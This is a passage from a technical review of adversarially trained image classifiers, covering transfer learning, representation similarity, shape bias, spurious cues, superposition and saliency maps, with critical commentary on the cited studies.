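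| Aircraft | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Food | 65.7 | 69.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 56.0 | 58.8 | 63.9 | 65.0 |
| Flowers | 91.8 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Pets | 91.9 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Mean of all 12 | 68.5 | 73.6 | 86.6 | 87.3 |

With fixed features, the robust networks gained 5.2 points on average, but more than half of that came from the two CIFAR datasets. On the other ten datasets, the mean gain was 2.7 points with fixed features and 0.5 with full fine-tuning.

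Image size probably explains much of the CIFAR results. The ImageNet networks take images 224 pixels wide, so a CIFAR image has to be enlarged sevenfold. Each original value then fills about 49 places, which makes any alteration about seven times as large in the ℓ2 norm. A budget of 3 on the enlarged image therefore corresponds to about 0.43 on the original, close to the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other datasets. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images of all 12 datasets to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the budget affected results on the other datasets much as it did on the CIFAR ones. The largest gains may therefore show mainly that robust networks work well on blurry images.

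Among networks adversarially trained at a budget of 3, those with higher clean accuracy on ImageNet also did better on CIFAR-10. But one architecture scored 73.7% on ImageNet with standard training and 56.8% with adversarial training, and after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 the adversarially trained version did better, with 97.3% against 96.1%. Salman and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness each help transfer separately.

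A plausible reason is that any pattern that predicts ImageNet labels can raise ImageNet accuracy, even if it is useless on other datasets. If adversarial training removes many of the patterns that are useless elsewhere, it lowers ImageNet accuracy without harming transfer. This is consistent with the experiments on non-robust features, but the transfer results don't test it directly, and Salman and colleagues don't identify the cause.

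They also used robust networks as starting points for detecting and outlining objects, and the best robust network beat the standard one on every task. On one detection dataset, however, the comparison was between the best of twelve robust networks and a single standard network, which favours the robust networks. They released their ImageNet models, so later researchers could compare robust and standard versions of the same architectures without training them.

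In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned 14,400 copies of four ImageNet ResNet-50s, one standard and three robust, on six datasets. They varied the number of layers updated and used training sets of ten sizes. When they fine-tuned three blocks of layers, the network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3 beat the standard one on all six datasets. Its lead was largest with few training images and on the datasets least like ImageNet, which were house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters. It also learned faster, but this saved little computation compared with the extra amount needed for adversarial training on ImageNet.

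The network trained against ℓ2 attacks also transferred better than the two trained against ℓ∞ attacks, at 4/255 and 8/255. The ℓ∞ networks may have had too large a budget, so the result doesn't show that the ℓ2 norm is better for transfer. On a 224 × 224 image, an ℓ∞ alteration of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 6.1, about twice the ℓ2 network's budget, and one of 8/255 can have a length of 12.2.

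Both studies used ResNets trained on ImageNet alone. Their gains don't automatically carry over to large transformers pretrained on far more images, because those networks already transfer well and have less room to improve.

### Similarity between layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two representations are. The researcher shows the same n images to two networks, or records two layers of one network, and puts the activations in tables X and Y. Each row is an image and each column is a unit, shifted so that its mean is zero. The linear version of CKA is

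$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if one representation is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if no unit in one is correlated with any unit in the other. If each table has only one column, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units.

Two networks can have a high similarity score even if they use different features. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, gives the example of one unit that detects cat ears and another that detects cat tails. Suppose 50 of 100 photographs show a cat, with the ears visible in all 50 and the tail in 45. The CKA between the two units is then 0.82.

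Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, used CKA to compare layers within and between networks. They trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and ResNet-50s on two small subsets of ImageNet at 4/255. In the standard networks, layers formed blocks, with similar representations within each block and different ones across blocks. In the robust networks, these blocks were less distinct, and even layers far apart had similar representations. A larger budget strengthened this effect, while widening the network changed little. Standard and robust networks with the same architecture had very different representations.

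Cianfarani and colleagues interpret this as layers in a robust network specialising less, because the harder task uses more of the network's capacity. That would agree with the benchmark finding that larger networks lose less accuracy. But CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and a few unusual images can dominate the score. Two layers could therefore score highly even if their activations differ in directions with less variation.

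They also used CKA to measure the similarity between each layer's activations on clean and attacked images. In the standard networks, the attack barely changed the early layers (up to a third of the network in the ImageNet subsets), but similarity fell almost to zero by the last layer. In the robust networks, similarity stayed high until roughly the last ten layers. The attack still reduced the robust CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 87.6% to 44.2%, so an attack can evidently change a network's answer while hardly affecting CKA in most layers.

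Attack size matters in such comparisons. Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024) report in *Not So Robust after All* that ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 scatter representations more than ℓ2 attacks do. But their ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 allows perturbations more than six times as large, measured in the ℓ2 norm, as their ℓ2 budget of 0.25.

CKA can also show when layers stop changing during training. In Cianfarani and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the early layers were close to their final state after ten epochs. The later layers kept changing, especially after about epoch 30, when the loss on attacked validation images began to rise. Robust overfitting therefore seems to happen mainly in the later layers.

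### Similarity between architectures

If all robust networks learned similar representations, studying one would teach researchers about the others. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, found evidence for this in ImageNet networks. Photographs of cats often show both ears and tails, so a network that uses only tails can appear similar to one that uses only ears. To avoid this problem, they measured CKA on inverted images, made by altering a photograph of another class until a network represents it much like the target image. If the network uses only cat tails, inverting its representation of a cat might add a tail to a toucan. A second network that looks for ears would then respond differently than it does to a cat.

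The average CKA between nine standard architectures was 0.67 on ordinary photographs. It was much lower on inverted images, so measuring CKA on ordinary photographs overstates how much standard networks have in common. As a network became more robust, its similarity to every other architecture rose. The overlap between robust and standard networks was asymmetric, which Jones and colleagues interpret as a sign that the two kinds of representation are entangled.

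Some of this increase may come from the inverted images themselves. Inversions of robust networks look like their targets, so almost any network could recognise the cat in them, whereas an inversion of a standard network still looks like a toucan.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed nearly the same measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. On CIFAR-10, standard ResNets scored high with one another. After adversarial training, ResNets and VGG networks (an older design without shortcut connections between layers) also scored high with each other.

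Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested the idea more widely. They used the released ImageNet models of Salman and colleagues and trained their own on CIFAR-10 and on 100 classes of ImageNet. They compared only networks trained at the same ℓ2 budget, using CKA and three other measures, including one based on how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks.

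| Comparison as the budget grows | Full ImageNet | ImageNet, 100 classes | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representations of inverted images | More similar | More similar | More similar |
| Representations of ordinary images | More similar | Clear trend only in nearest neighbours | Clear trend only in nearest neighbours |

Robust networks also disagreed more often than standard ones about the class of ordinary images. Their lower accuracy could explain some of this, since two networks can be wrong in different ways. But Klabunde and colleagues found that, on three of the four measures, the ImageNet networks' representations were no less similar for images on which the networks disagreed. They then replaced each robust network's final layer with a new one trained on clean images. The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals, yet most agreed with one another more often than the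 standard networks did.

The disagreements thus seem to arise largely in the final layer. Findings about one robust ImageNet network's representation may well apply to another's, but the two networks may still use their representations to reach different decisions. The mixed results on the smaller datasets suggest that the training data matter as much as robustness.

### Shape and texture

Similarity scores don't show which visual cues the networks share. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test for this, using images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. A standard ResNet-50 classified an image of a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant".

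Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, gave 1,200 such images to standard and robust versions of three architectures, with an ℓ2 budget of 3 for the robust networks. They also altered ordinary photographs to remove either texture or shape. To remove shape, they cut the photographs into patches and shuffled them. Each pair of figures in the table gives the standard network's result first, then the robust network's. The first row gives the share of answers that matched the shape, among those that matched either cue. The other rows give accuracy on altered photographs that both networks had classified correctly before the alteration.

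| Test | AlexNet (%) | GoogLeNet (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape chosen over texture | 26.4 → 65.3 | 25.1 → 65.6 | 22.2 → 70.4 |
| Shuffled patches | 34.6 → 16.9 | 49.7 → 31.2 | 58.0 → 34.5 |
| Random painting styles | 6.3 → 9.1 | 13.7 → 12.5 | 10.7 → 15.6 |
| Pure black and white | 20.1 → 35.3 | 43.5 → 44.6 | 17.0 → 53.9 |
| Silhouettes | 7.7 → 9.3 | 10.2 → 24.1 | 4.0 → 22.3 |
| 15 common corruptions | 35.1 → 44.9 | 58.3 → 38.8 | 56.9 → 48.8 |

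The switch from texture to shape is large and appears in all three architectures. The robust networks still misclassify most silhouettes, though, so a network that classifies by shape when the two cues conflict may still be poor at recognising objects by shape alone.

Lower clean accuracy could cause such differences. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, checked this with a deliberately under-trained standard ResNet-18, whose clean accuracy was close to that of the robust networks. They tested the networks on restyled photographs from Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256, which has 257 object categories. The restyled columns include only photographs that the network had recognised in their original form.

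| Training | Caltech-256, clean (%) | Caltech-256, restyled (%) | Tiny ImageNet, clean (%) | Tiny ImageNet, restyled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3 | 16.8 | 72.0 | 7.3 |
| Standard, under-trained | 69.0 | 9.8 | 60.4 | 7.2 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, budget 1 | 79.1 | 22.1 | 69.4 | 18.3 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, budget 8 | 66.4 | 19.8 | 54.4 | 18.8 |

The under-trained network did no better on restyled images than the fully trained one, so low accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Training with the smallest perturbation budget gave nearly all the benefit and lowered clean accuracy by only three or four points, though these networks scored under 2% in the paper's robustness test. One network trained with FGSM had almost no robustness under PGD on Tiny ImageNet, yet recognised 15.1% of the restyled images. A network can therefore rely less on texture without being very robust.

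Training on restyled photographs adds little robustness. Utrera and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on both ordinary and restyled ImageNet photographs. Under a weak attack, it was 38.5% accurate, compared with 34.7% for a network trained only on ordinary photographs.

Data augmentation can also shift the balance between texture and shape, even without adversarial examples. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that adding colour distortion, noise and blur to the training images substantially reduced texture bias, while random cropping increased it. Adversarial training may work partly in the same way, by making fine texture unreliable. Comparing a robust network with a standard one that used different augmentation can't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of augmentation.

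### Fine detail and common corruptions

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. Fine textures and pixel noise have high frequencies, and broad patches of light and dark have low ones. A network that is insensitive to high frequencies would do well on many shape tests even without a special ability to recognise whole shapes.

There is some direct evidence that robust networks ignore pixel noise. Chen and colleagues measured the total variation of the convolutional filters, which is low when neighbouring weights are similar. Adversarial training reduced the average from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet. Smooth filters average out pixel noise, and in the robust AlexNet, added noise hardly changed how smooth the first layer's outputs were. In ResNet-50, however, the average rose slightly, from 18.4 to 20.0, even though that network shifted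 most towards shape, so smoother filters can't fully explain the shift.

Utrera and colleagues removed fine detail from photographs of 101 object categories by lowering their resolution or filtering out high frequencies. The robust network transferred better than the standard one to both versions. This agrees with its large advantage on enlarged CIFAR images.

The results on shuffled patches are harder to explain by frequency alone, because shuffling rearranges the patches but keeps the fine and coarse detail within each one. The robust networks lost much more accuracy on these images, which suggests that they use the larger layout of an object. Shuffling also creates straight edges between the patches, which may disturb a network that relies on outlines.

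A preference for shape doesn't reliably improve accuracy on images corrupted by noise, blur, bad weather and the like. In the table above, adversarial training raised AlexNet's accuracy on these corruptions by 10 points but lowered GoogLeNet's by 20 and ResNet-50's by 8. An experiment on only one of these architectures could therefore have suggested either that adversarial training helps with corruptions or that it hurts.

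### Backgrounds and other spurious cues

A spurious cue predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means, such as water in images of ships. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that robust networks often rely on such cues more than standard ones do, even though the saliency maps of robust networks tend to trace the object.

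Their explanation starts from linear regression. For a model that predicts y as θ·x, the worst alteration simply adds to the size of the error:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(y-\theta\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-\theta\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

The q-norm is again the dual of the attack's norm. Suppose a core feature determines y and a spurious feature nearly always has the same value. The model can put all its weight on the core feature or split it between the two. The table shows how far an attack with budget ε can move the prediction in each case.

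| Weights (core, spurious) | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.00ε | 1.00ε |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.71ε | 1.00ε |
| 1/2 and 1/6, spurious feature three times as large | 0.53ε | 0.67ε |

Splitting weight between the core and spurious features helps against an ℓ2 attack because the attacker has to divide the perturbation budget between them. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full ε, so splitting the weight helps only if the spurious feature has a larger scale than the core one. Adversarial training should therefore increase reliance on spurious cues, more consistently with ℓ2 attacks than with ℓ∞ attacks.

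Moayeri and colleagues tested this prediction with 20 robust ImageNet networks, ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained in both norms at five budgets each. One test used objects pasted onto new backgrounds, either from photographs of the same class or from random ones. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a network depends on the usual background. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger gap than the standard networks. Random backgrounds lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 budget of 5 by a relative 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

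In a second test, they trained a new final layer on each network to tell land birds from water birds. In 95% of the training images, the bird appeared on its usual background. Accuracy fell when test images showed birds on an unusual background, and it fell further in all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks than in the matching standard networks. The gaps in both tests mostly grew with the budget. Because the architecture stays the same while the budget changes, this pattern is better evidence than a single comparison between a robust and a standard network.

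They also tried to separate the effect from that of lower clean accuracy. On images with common corruptions, which damage both object and background, the robust and standard networks kept about the same share of their ImageNet accuracy. On ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in unusual places, the robust networks kept a smaller share. But ObjectNet also changes the angle and rotation of the objects, which may also reduce the accuracy of a network that relies on outlines. The tests with pasted backgrounds are more convincing because they leave the object unchanged.

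These results don't contradict the tests of shape and texture, since a network can prefer an animal's outline to its fur and still use the grass around it. Moayeri and colleagues also added a spurious cue to CIFAR-10, tinting most images from five of the classes slightly red and most from the other five slightly green. The trained networks were more accurate under attack when the tint predicted the class more reliably, as long as the test images followed the same rule. A feature can therefore be robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, meaning that it still predicts the label under attack, without being part of the object.

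## Experiments on features and superposition inside the network

Transfer and similarity scores describe a representation as a whole. Other researchers try to separate it into individual features, such as fur or a wheel rim, and count them before and after adversarial training. Here, a feature is a property of the input that a layer represents as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across its units. One hypothesis is that standard networks are fragile and hard to interpret because they pack too many features into each layer, and that adversarial training helps with both problems by reducing the packing. The evidence for this is good in small artificial networks but mixed in image classifiers.

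### Five features in two units

A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, the layer encodes more than n features by using directions that overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two units and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the networks encoded the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks encoded all five, in directions arranged like the points of a pentagon.

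Overlap has a cost when a later layer reads a feature back. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the layer's activations h are the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ, and the readout of feature j is

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is the interference from other features. In the pentagon, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two. If feature 1 is absent and both its neighbours are fully active, its readout is 0.62 instead of 0. Both neighbours are seldom active together when features are rare. A network can remove weak interference by subtracting a small constant from each readout and setting negative results to zero.

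### How interference helps an attacker

An attacker can produce combinations of features that rarely occur in ordinary data. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) derived the best attack for a simple linear classifier in which each input value is evidence for one class and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. To move the answer from class s to class t with the smallest ℓ2 change, the attacker alters the evidence for each class i in proportion to vᵢ·(vₜ − vₛ).

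Suppose there are five classes and the input contains evidence only for class 1. The table shows the input at the point where the classifier scores classes 1 and 2 equally.

| Input | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | ℓ2 length of the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered, five units, no overlap | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
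| Altered, two units, pentagon | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0 | −0.22 | 0.37 |

Without overlap, the attacker has to make the evidence for the two classes equal, so the altered input really is ambiguous. With the pentagon, an alteration half as large is enough, and class 1 still has by far the most evidence. The largest changes are to the evidence for classes 3 and 5, which affect the decision only because their directions overlap with those of classes 1 and 2.

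In larger layers, many tiny overlaps can add up to a large total. Suppose a layer represents 400 features in 200 units, with a typical overlap of 0.05 between any two. If five features are active on an ordinary input, they add at most about 0.25 to the readout of a sixth, and usually less because some overlaps are negative. An attacker can change all 399 other features by 0.05 each, in whichever direction raises the readout. Each change contributes only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, but together they add about 1.0, so an absent feature appears fully present. Changing that feature directly by 0.05 would add only 0.05.

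Stevinson and colleagues confirmed that PGD finds such attacks. In their artificial task, the cosine similarity between PGD's changes and the predicted ones was between 0.92 and 0.97. When the layer had as many units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Superposition is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, though other flaws might also do so.

The link is weaker in photograph classifiers with ordinary layers. The group trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's effect on the classes not involved in it. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Without a narrow layer it was 0.14, unless strong weight decay confined the representation to a few dimensions. These measurements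 cover only the class directions in the last layer, so interference between features in earlier layers could still matter. Overlap in the last layer may matter more on ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network, nobody knows the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to find them. It turns a layer's activations x into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

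$$z=\max(0,\;Wx+b),\qquad x'=\sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

Each entry of z is a candidate feature with its own direction dᵢ. Training makes x′ as close as possible to x while penalising the total activity in z, so that the autoencoder uses few entries for each image. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest entries instead of using this penalty. People can often name what an entry responds to, but an accurate reconstruction of x doesn't prove that the network itself computes with these features.

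### Evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, first tested the hypothesis in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units. The weight vector of a learned feature has a length of about 1, and that of an ignored feature has a length near 0. The sum of the squared weights is therefore roughly the number of learned features, and dividing it by 20 gives the features per dimension. A network that learns all 100 features has about five per dimension, while a network without superposition has at most one.

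Researchers trained 30 networks on data in which features ranged from always present to present 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations with a norm one-tenth that of the input. The researchers then trained the same range of networks on equal parts clean and perturbed data. When features were equally rare, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. The average overlap between features was about twice as large in standard networks as in adversarially trained ones.

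But the number of features per dimension doesn't fully determine vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, even though superposition was higher than before. The robust networks also resisted attacks better than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others.

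For real images, Gorton and Lewis used the ImageNet ResNet-18s released by Salman and colleagues, trained at ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They trained TopK autoencoders with 8, 16 or 32 active entries on the output of each of the four main stages. For the same number of active entries, reconstruction error was lower on more robust networks. A simple difference in scale can't explain this, because they standardised the activations first.

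They describe the error as a proxy, because nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network. They reason that an autoencoder does worse when it has more features to describe and those features overlap more. They could think of no other change that would lower the error, but robust activations could plausibly lower it by varying in fewer ways. Suppose that a layer's activations are always a mixture of eight directions at right angles. An autoencoder with eight active entries could rebuild them perfectly. If another layer used 20 such directions at once, the same kind of autoencoder would leave some error. The errors would differ even though neither layer has any superposition. Robust networks ignore much of the detail in an image, so their activations may well vary in fewer ways.

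The paper also calls its networks ResNet-18s but gives the widths of their four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512, so either the name or the widths must be wrong. The error may not affect the direction of the result, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to find out which network to use.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder entries were active on clean and attacked images. In the last stage, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128. In the earlier stages, PGD raised it by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. They interpret this as a sign that the attack activates many interfering features. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may also use extra entries simply because attacked activations differ from those it was trained on.

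### Evidence that adversarial training can add features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training sometimes has the opposite effect. They also start from a sparse autoencoder, but instead of its error they measure how evenly its entries share the total activity. If pᵢ is entry i's share of all the activity over many images, the number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

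$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad \psi=\frac{F}{N}$$

N is the number of units in the layer, and ψ is the group's measure of superposition. Suppose an autoencoder finds four features in a layer of two units.

| Shares of activity | Entropy | Effective features, F | Superposition, ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
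| 1.00, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Under this measure, four equally active features count as four, while one dominant feature and three weak ones count as about two and a half. In toy networks with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the weights. The absolute number depends on the size and settings of the autoencoder, so the group recommends comparing only networks measured in the same way.

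They used PGD to train fully connected networks, small convolutional networks and ResNet-18s of several widths on handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They made some tasks easier by using only two, three or five of the ten classes. For each network, they fitted a line to the number of effective features against the training budget, using both clean and attacked images, and divided its slope by the feature count without adversarial training. After this division, a slope of 1 means that a training budget of 0.1 adds 10% to the original count, and a slope of −1 means it removes 10%.

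The results depended on how hard the task was relative to the network's size. With two classes, adversarial training added features, sometimes doubling their number. With ten classes, it tended to remove them, by up to 60%, mostly in the early layers. But single-layer networks with only 8 units or filters lost features on every digit task, while those with 512 units or 64 filters gained features even with all ten digits. The table shows how the slope changed with the task and the network.

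| Change | Networks and data | Effect on the slope |
|---|---|---|
| One step up in difficulty (2, 3, 5, then 10 classes) | Fully connected and convolutional, digits and clothing | −0.745 |
| 2.7 times as many units or filters | Single-layer, digits | +0.220 |
| 2.7 times the width | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | +31.0 |

The group fitted width on a natural logarithmic scale, where a factor of about 2.7 is one unit. At a budget of 0.3, one step up in difficulty therefore lowers the feature count by about 22% of its original value, compared with the easier task.

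The budgets used for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were probably much smaller than the 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 the paper lists. At double the normal width the slope was nearly 80, so a budget of 0.1 would mean nine times the original number of features, but the largest increase reported in any layer is about fourfold. At the usual budget of 8/255, a slope of 80 gives about 3.5 times the original number, which is consistent with that maximum. The slopes for digits and CIFAR-10 are therefore hard to compare, and the CIFAR-10 trend comes from only four widths.

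The ResNet-18 results also varied by layer. At normal width, early layers lost up to half their effective features while late layers gained up to four times as many. At a quarter of that width, the gain in the late layers disappeared. Bereska and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that early layers process fine detail that attacks exploit easily, so the network has to discard some of it, and that wide late layers have room for extra features that help with defence.

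Some results don't fit a simple rule based on difficulty and size. With three classes, a budget of 0.1 often added features, while a budget of 0.3 reduced the number below the original. Some fully connected networks had fewer features with two classes than with three. Still, the large increases in wide networks count against the idea that adversarial training always works by reducing the number of features. They also weaken a common explanation of why robust networks look easier to interpret, since a network with more features isn't obviously simpler.

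### Which features disappear

Gorton and Lewis didn't explain why adversarial training would reduce superposition. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training leaves fewer features to share the same units because it removes non-robust features, which predict well on clean data but which an attack can reverse.

Elimadi used the same toy design, with 100 features and 20 units, and labelled 30 features robust and 70 non-robust in advance. The robust ones were multiplied by 6.0 and the non-robust ones by 0.2. A feature counted as dropped if the length of its direction fell below 0.01. At all four levels of sparsity tested, from 0.78 to 0.90, the adversarially trained network dropped the 70 non-robust features and kept the other 30.

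The size of the features explains much of this apparent confirmation. At a sparsity of 0.90, each feature is present about 10% of the time, so an input typically contains three robust features with values near 5.7 and seven non-robust ones with values near 0.19. The network is trained to minimise squared error, and the non-robust features make up only about 0.3% of the squared signal, so ignoring them all adds almost nothing to its error. The attack is a tenth as long as the average input, or about 0.9. That is nearly five times the value of an active non-robust feature, enough to swamp it, but only a sixth of the value of an active robust one.

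Low amplitude alone doesn't explain why features were dropped, because the standard network dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90. Adversarial training clearly made a difference. But the threshold of 0.01 for counting a feature as kept is very lenient, since a fully learned feature has a length of about 1, so the standard network may have kept some of these features only weakly.

The experiment shows that adversarial training drops features that are small compared with the attack, as it does in the linear classifier described earlier. It is weaker evidence about non-robust features in photographs, because those features predict a label, while the toy network has no labels and only reconstructs its input. The experiment also can't show where the cutoff lies, because it used only two amplitudes that were far apart. Elimadi notes that the networks can be sensitive to the ratio of the amplitudes.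 Varying the amplitude gradually at several attack sizes would show whether the cutoff changes with attack size. Using features of equal amplitude that differ in how well they predict a label would test the original idea more directly.

An earlier experiment in the same paper avoids the amplitude problem. All 100 features had the same distribution, and the adversarially trained networks still dropped more of them than the standard networks did. At a sparsity of 0.90, an active feature was about three times as large as the attack, so the attack could not overwhelm it. This result supports the claim that adversarial training reduces the number of features in a crowded layer, but not the claim that it singles out non-robust ones, because no feature was designed to be less robust than another.

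### Whether the studies conflict

Gorton and Lewis report less superposition after adversarial training, while Bereska and colleagues report more in some networks. Both can be right, partly because the toy networks were designed to have many more features than units. A layer with 20 units for 100 features has little spare capacity, and in such cases Bereska and colleagues also find that adversarial training removes features. A ResNet-18 that has to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes may have similarly little spare capacity, while a wide ResNet-18 with ten CIFAR-10 classes has much more.

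In the four-feature example, making the shares of activity equal raises the number of effective features, F, from 2.56 to 4, although the features and the overlaps between their directions stay the same. An increase in F can therefore mean that a network uses its existing features more evenly, not that it has packed in more of them. The rebuilding error, in contrast, can fall because activations vary in fewer ways. A robust network could in principle have both a lower rebuilding error and more effective features than a standard one.

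The results from wide networks contradict the stronger claim that a network becomes robust only by encoding fewer features, if F tracks superposition in real networks as it does in toy ones. The most useful next experiment would compute both measures on the same networks, such as the released ImageNet models, with wide and narrow versions of each. So far, the evidence supports a reduction in crowded toy networks, but the effect on ordinary image classifiers is uncertain.

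### Simpler features and simpler computations

Even if adversarial training simplifies the features in a layer, the computation that uses them may be no easier to follow. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested this in the language model GPT-2 Small by measuring the circuit for one grammatical task. A circuit is the set of internal connections needed to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. The robust version of the model had 26% fewer active autoencoder features than the standard one, but its circuit was no smaller when it had to recover up to 85% of the behaviour. It was smaller, by a factor of four to eight, only at 90% and 95%.

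Late in 2026, researchers also challenged the view that networks mix unrelated concepts. Superposition had been the leading explanation for units that seem to respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that this explanation was wrong for the image network InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. It reports that newer architectural components made 99–100% of the units in the network's last layer easy to interpret, without any change in size or training data. In language models, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), published by Anthropic, found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

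If Cammarata is right about image networks, their units can become readable without adversarial training, and the confusing units in older networks are poor evidence of superposition. Readable units wouldn't rule out the interference that attacks exploit in toy networks, because features could still overlap across many units even if each unit mainly represents one feature. Measuring how easily attacks fool the redesigned InceptionV1 would test whether a network with readable units is also more robust.

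## Tests of whether robust models' saliency maps explain their decisions

Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of an image led to a network's answer. The maps of robust networks look far more convincing than those of standard networks, but this only makes them plausible, meaning that they mark what a person would expect. A good map should also be stable, changing little when the image changes little, and faithful, marking what the network actually uses.

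A map can have one of these properties without the others. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) point out in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* that a map identical for every image is perfectly stable but explains nothing, while a faithful map of an erratic network must be erratic too. A faithful map can also look wrong, for instance when a network recognises ships by the water around them.

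Some popular saliency methods fail even simple checks. *Guided backpropagation* sets negative values to zero at each layer while it computes the gradient, which produces sharp maps. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, cite a proof that these maps partly reconstruct the input image and have little to do with the network's decision. They warn that the attractive gradients of robust networks could mislead in the same way.

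*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) tests whether a saliency map depends on how the image file stores its colours. Suppose one network computes a score of 2x from a pixel x that runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A second network receives x − 1 instead and adds 2 to its score, so the two networks always give the same score. Both have a gradient of 2, so plain gradients pass the test. Gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the input value, fails because it gives a white pixel 2 in the first network and 0 in the second.

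Integrated gradients, another common method, also fails if its reference image is simply all zeros. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference image u to the image x:

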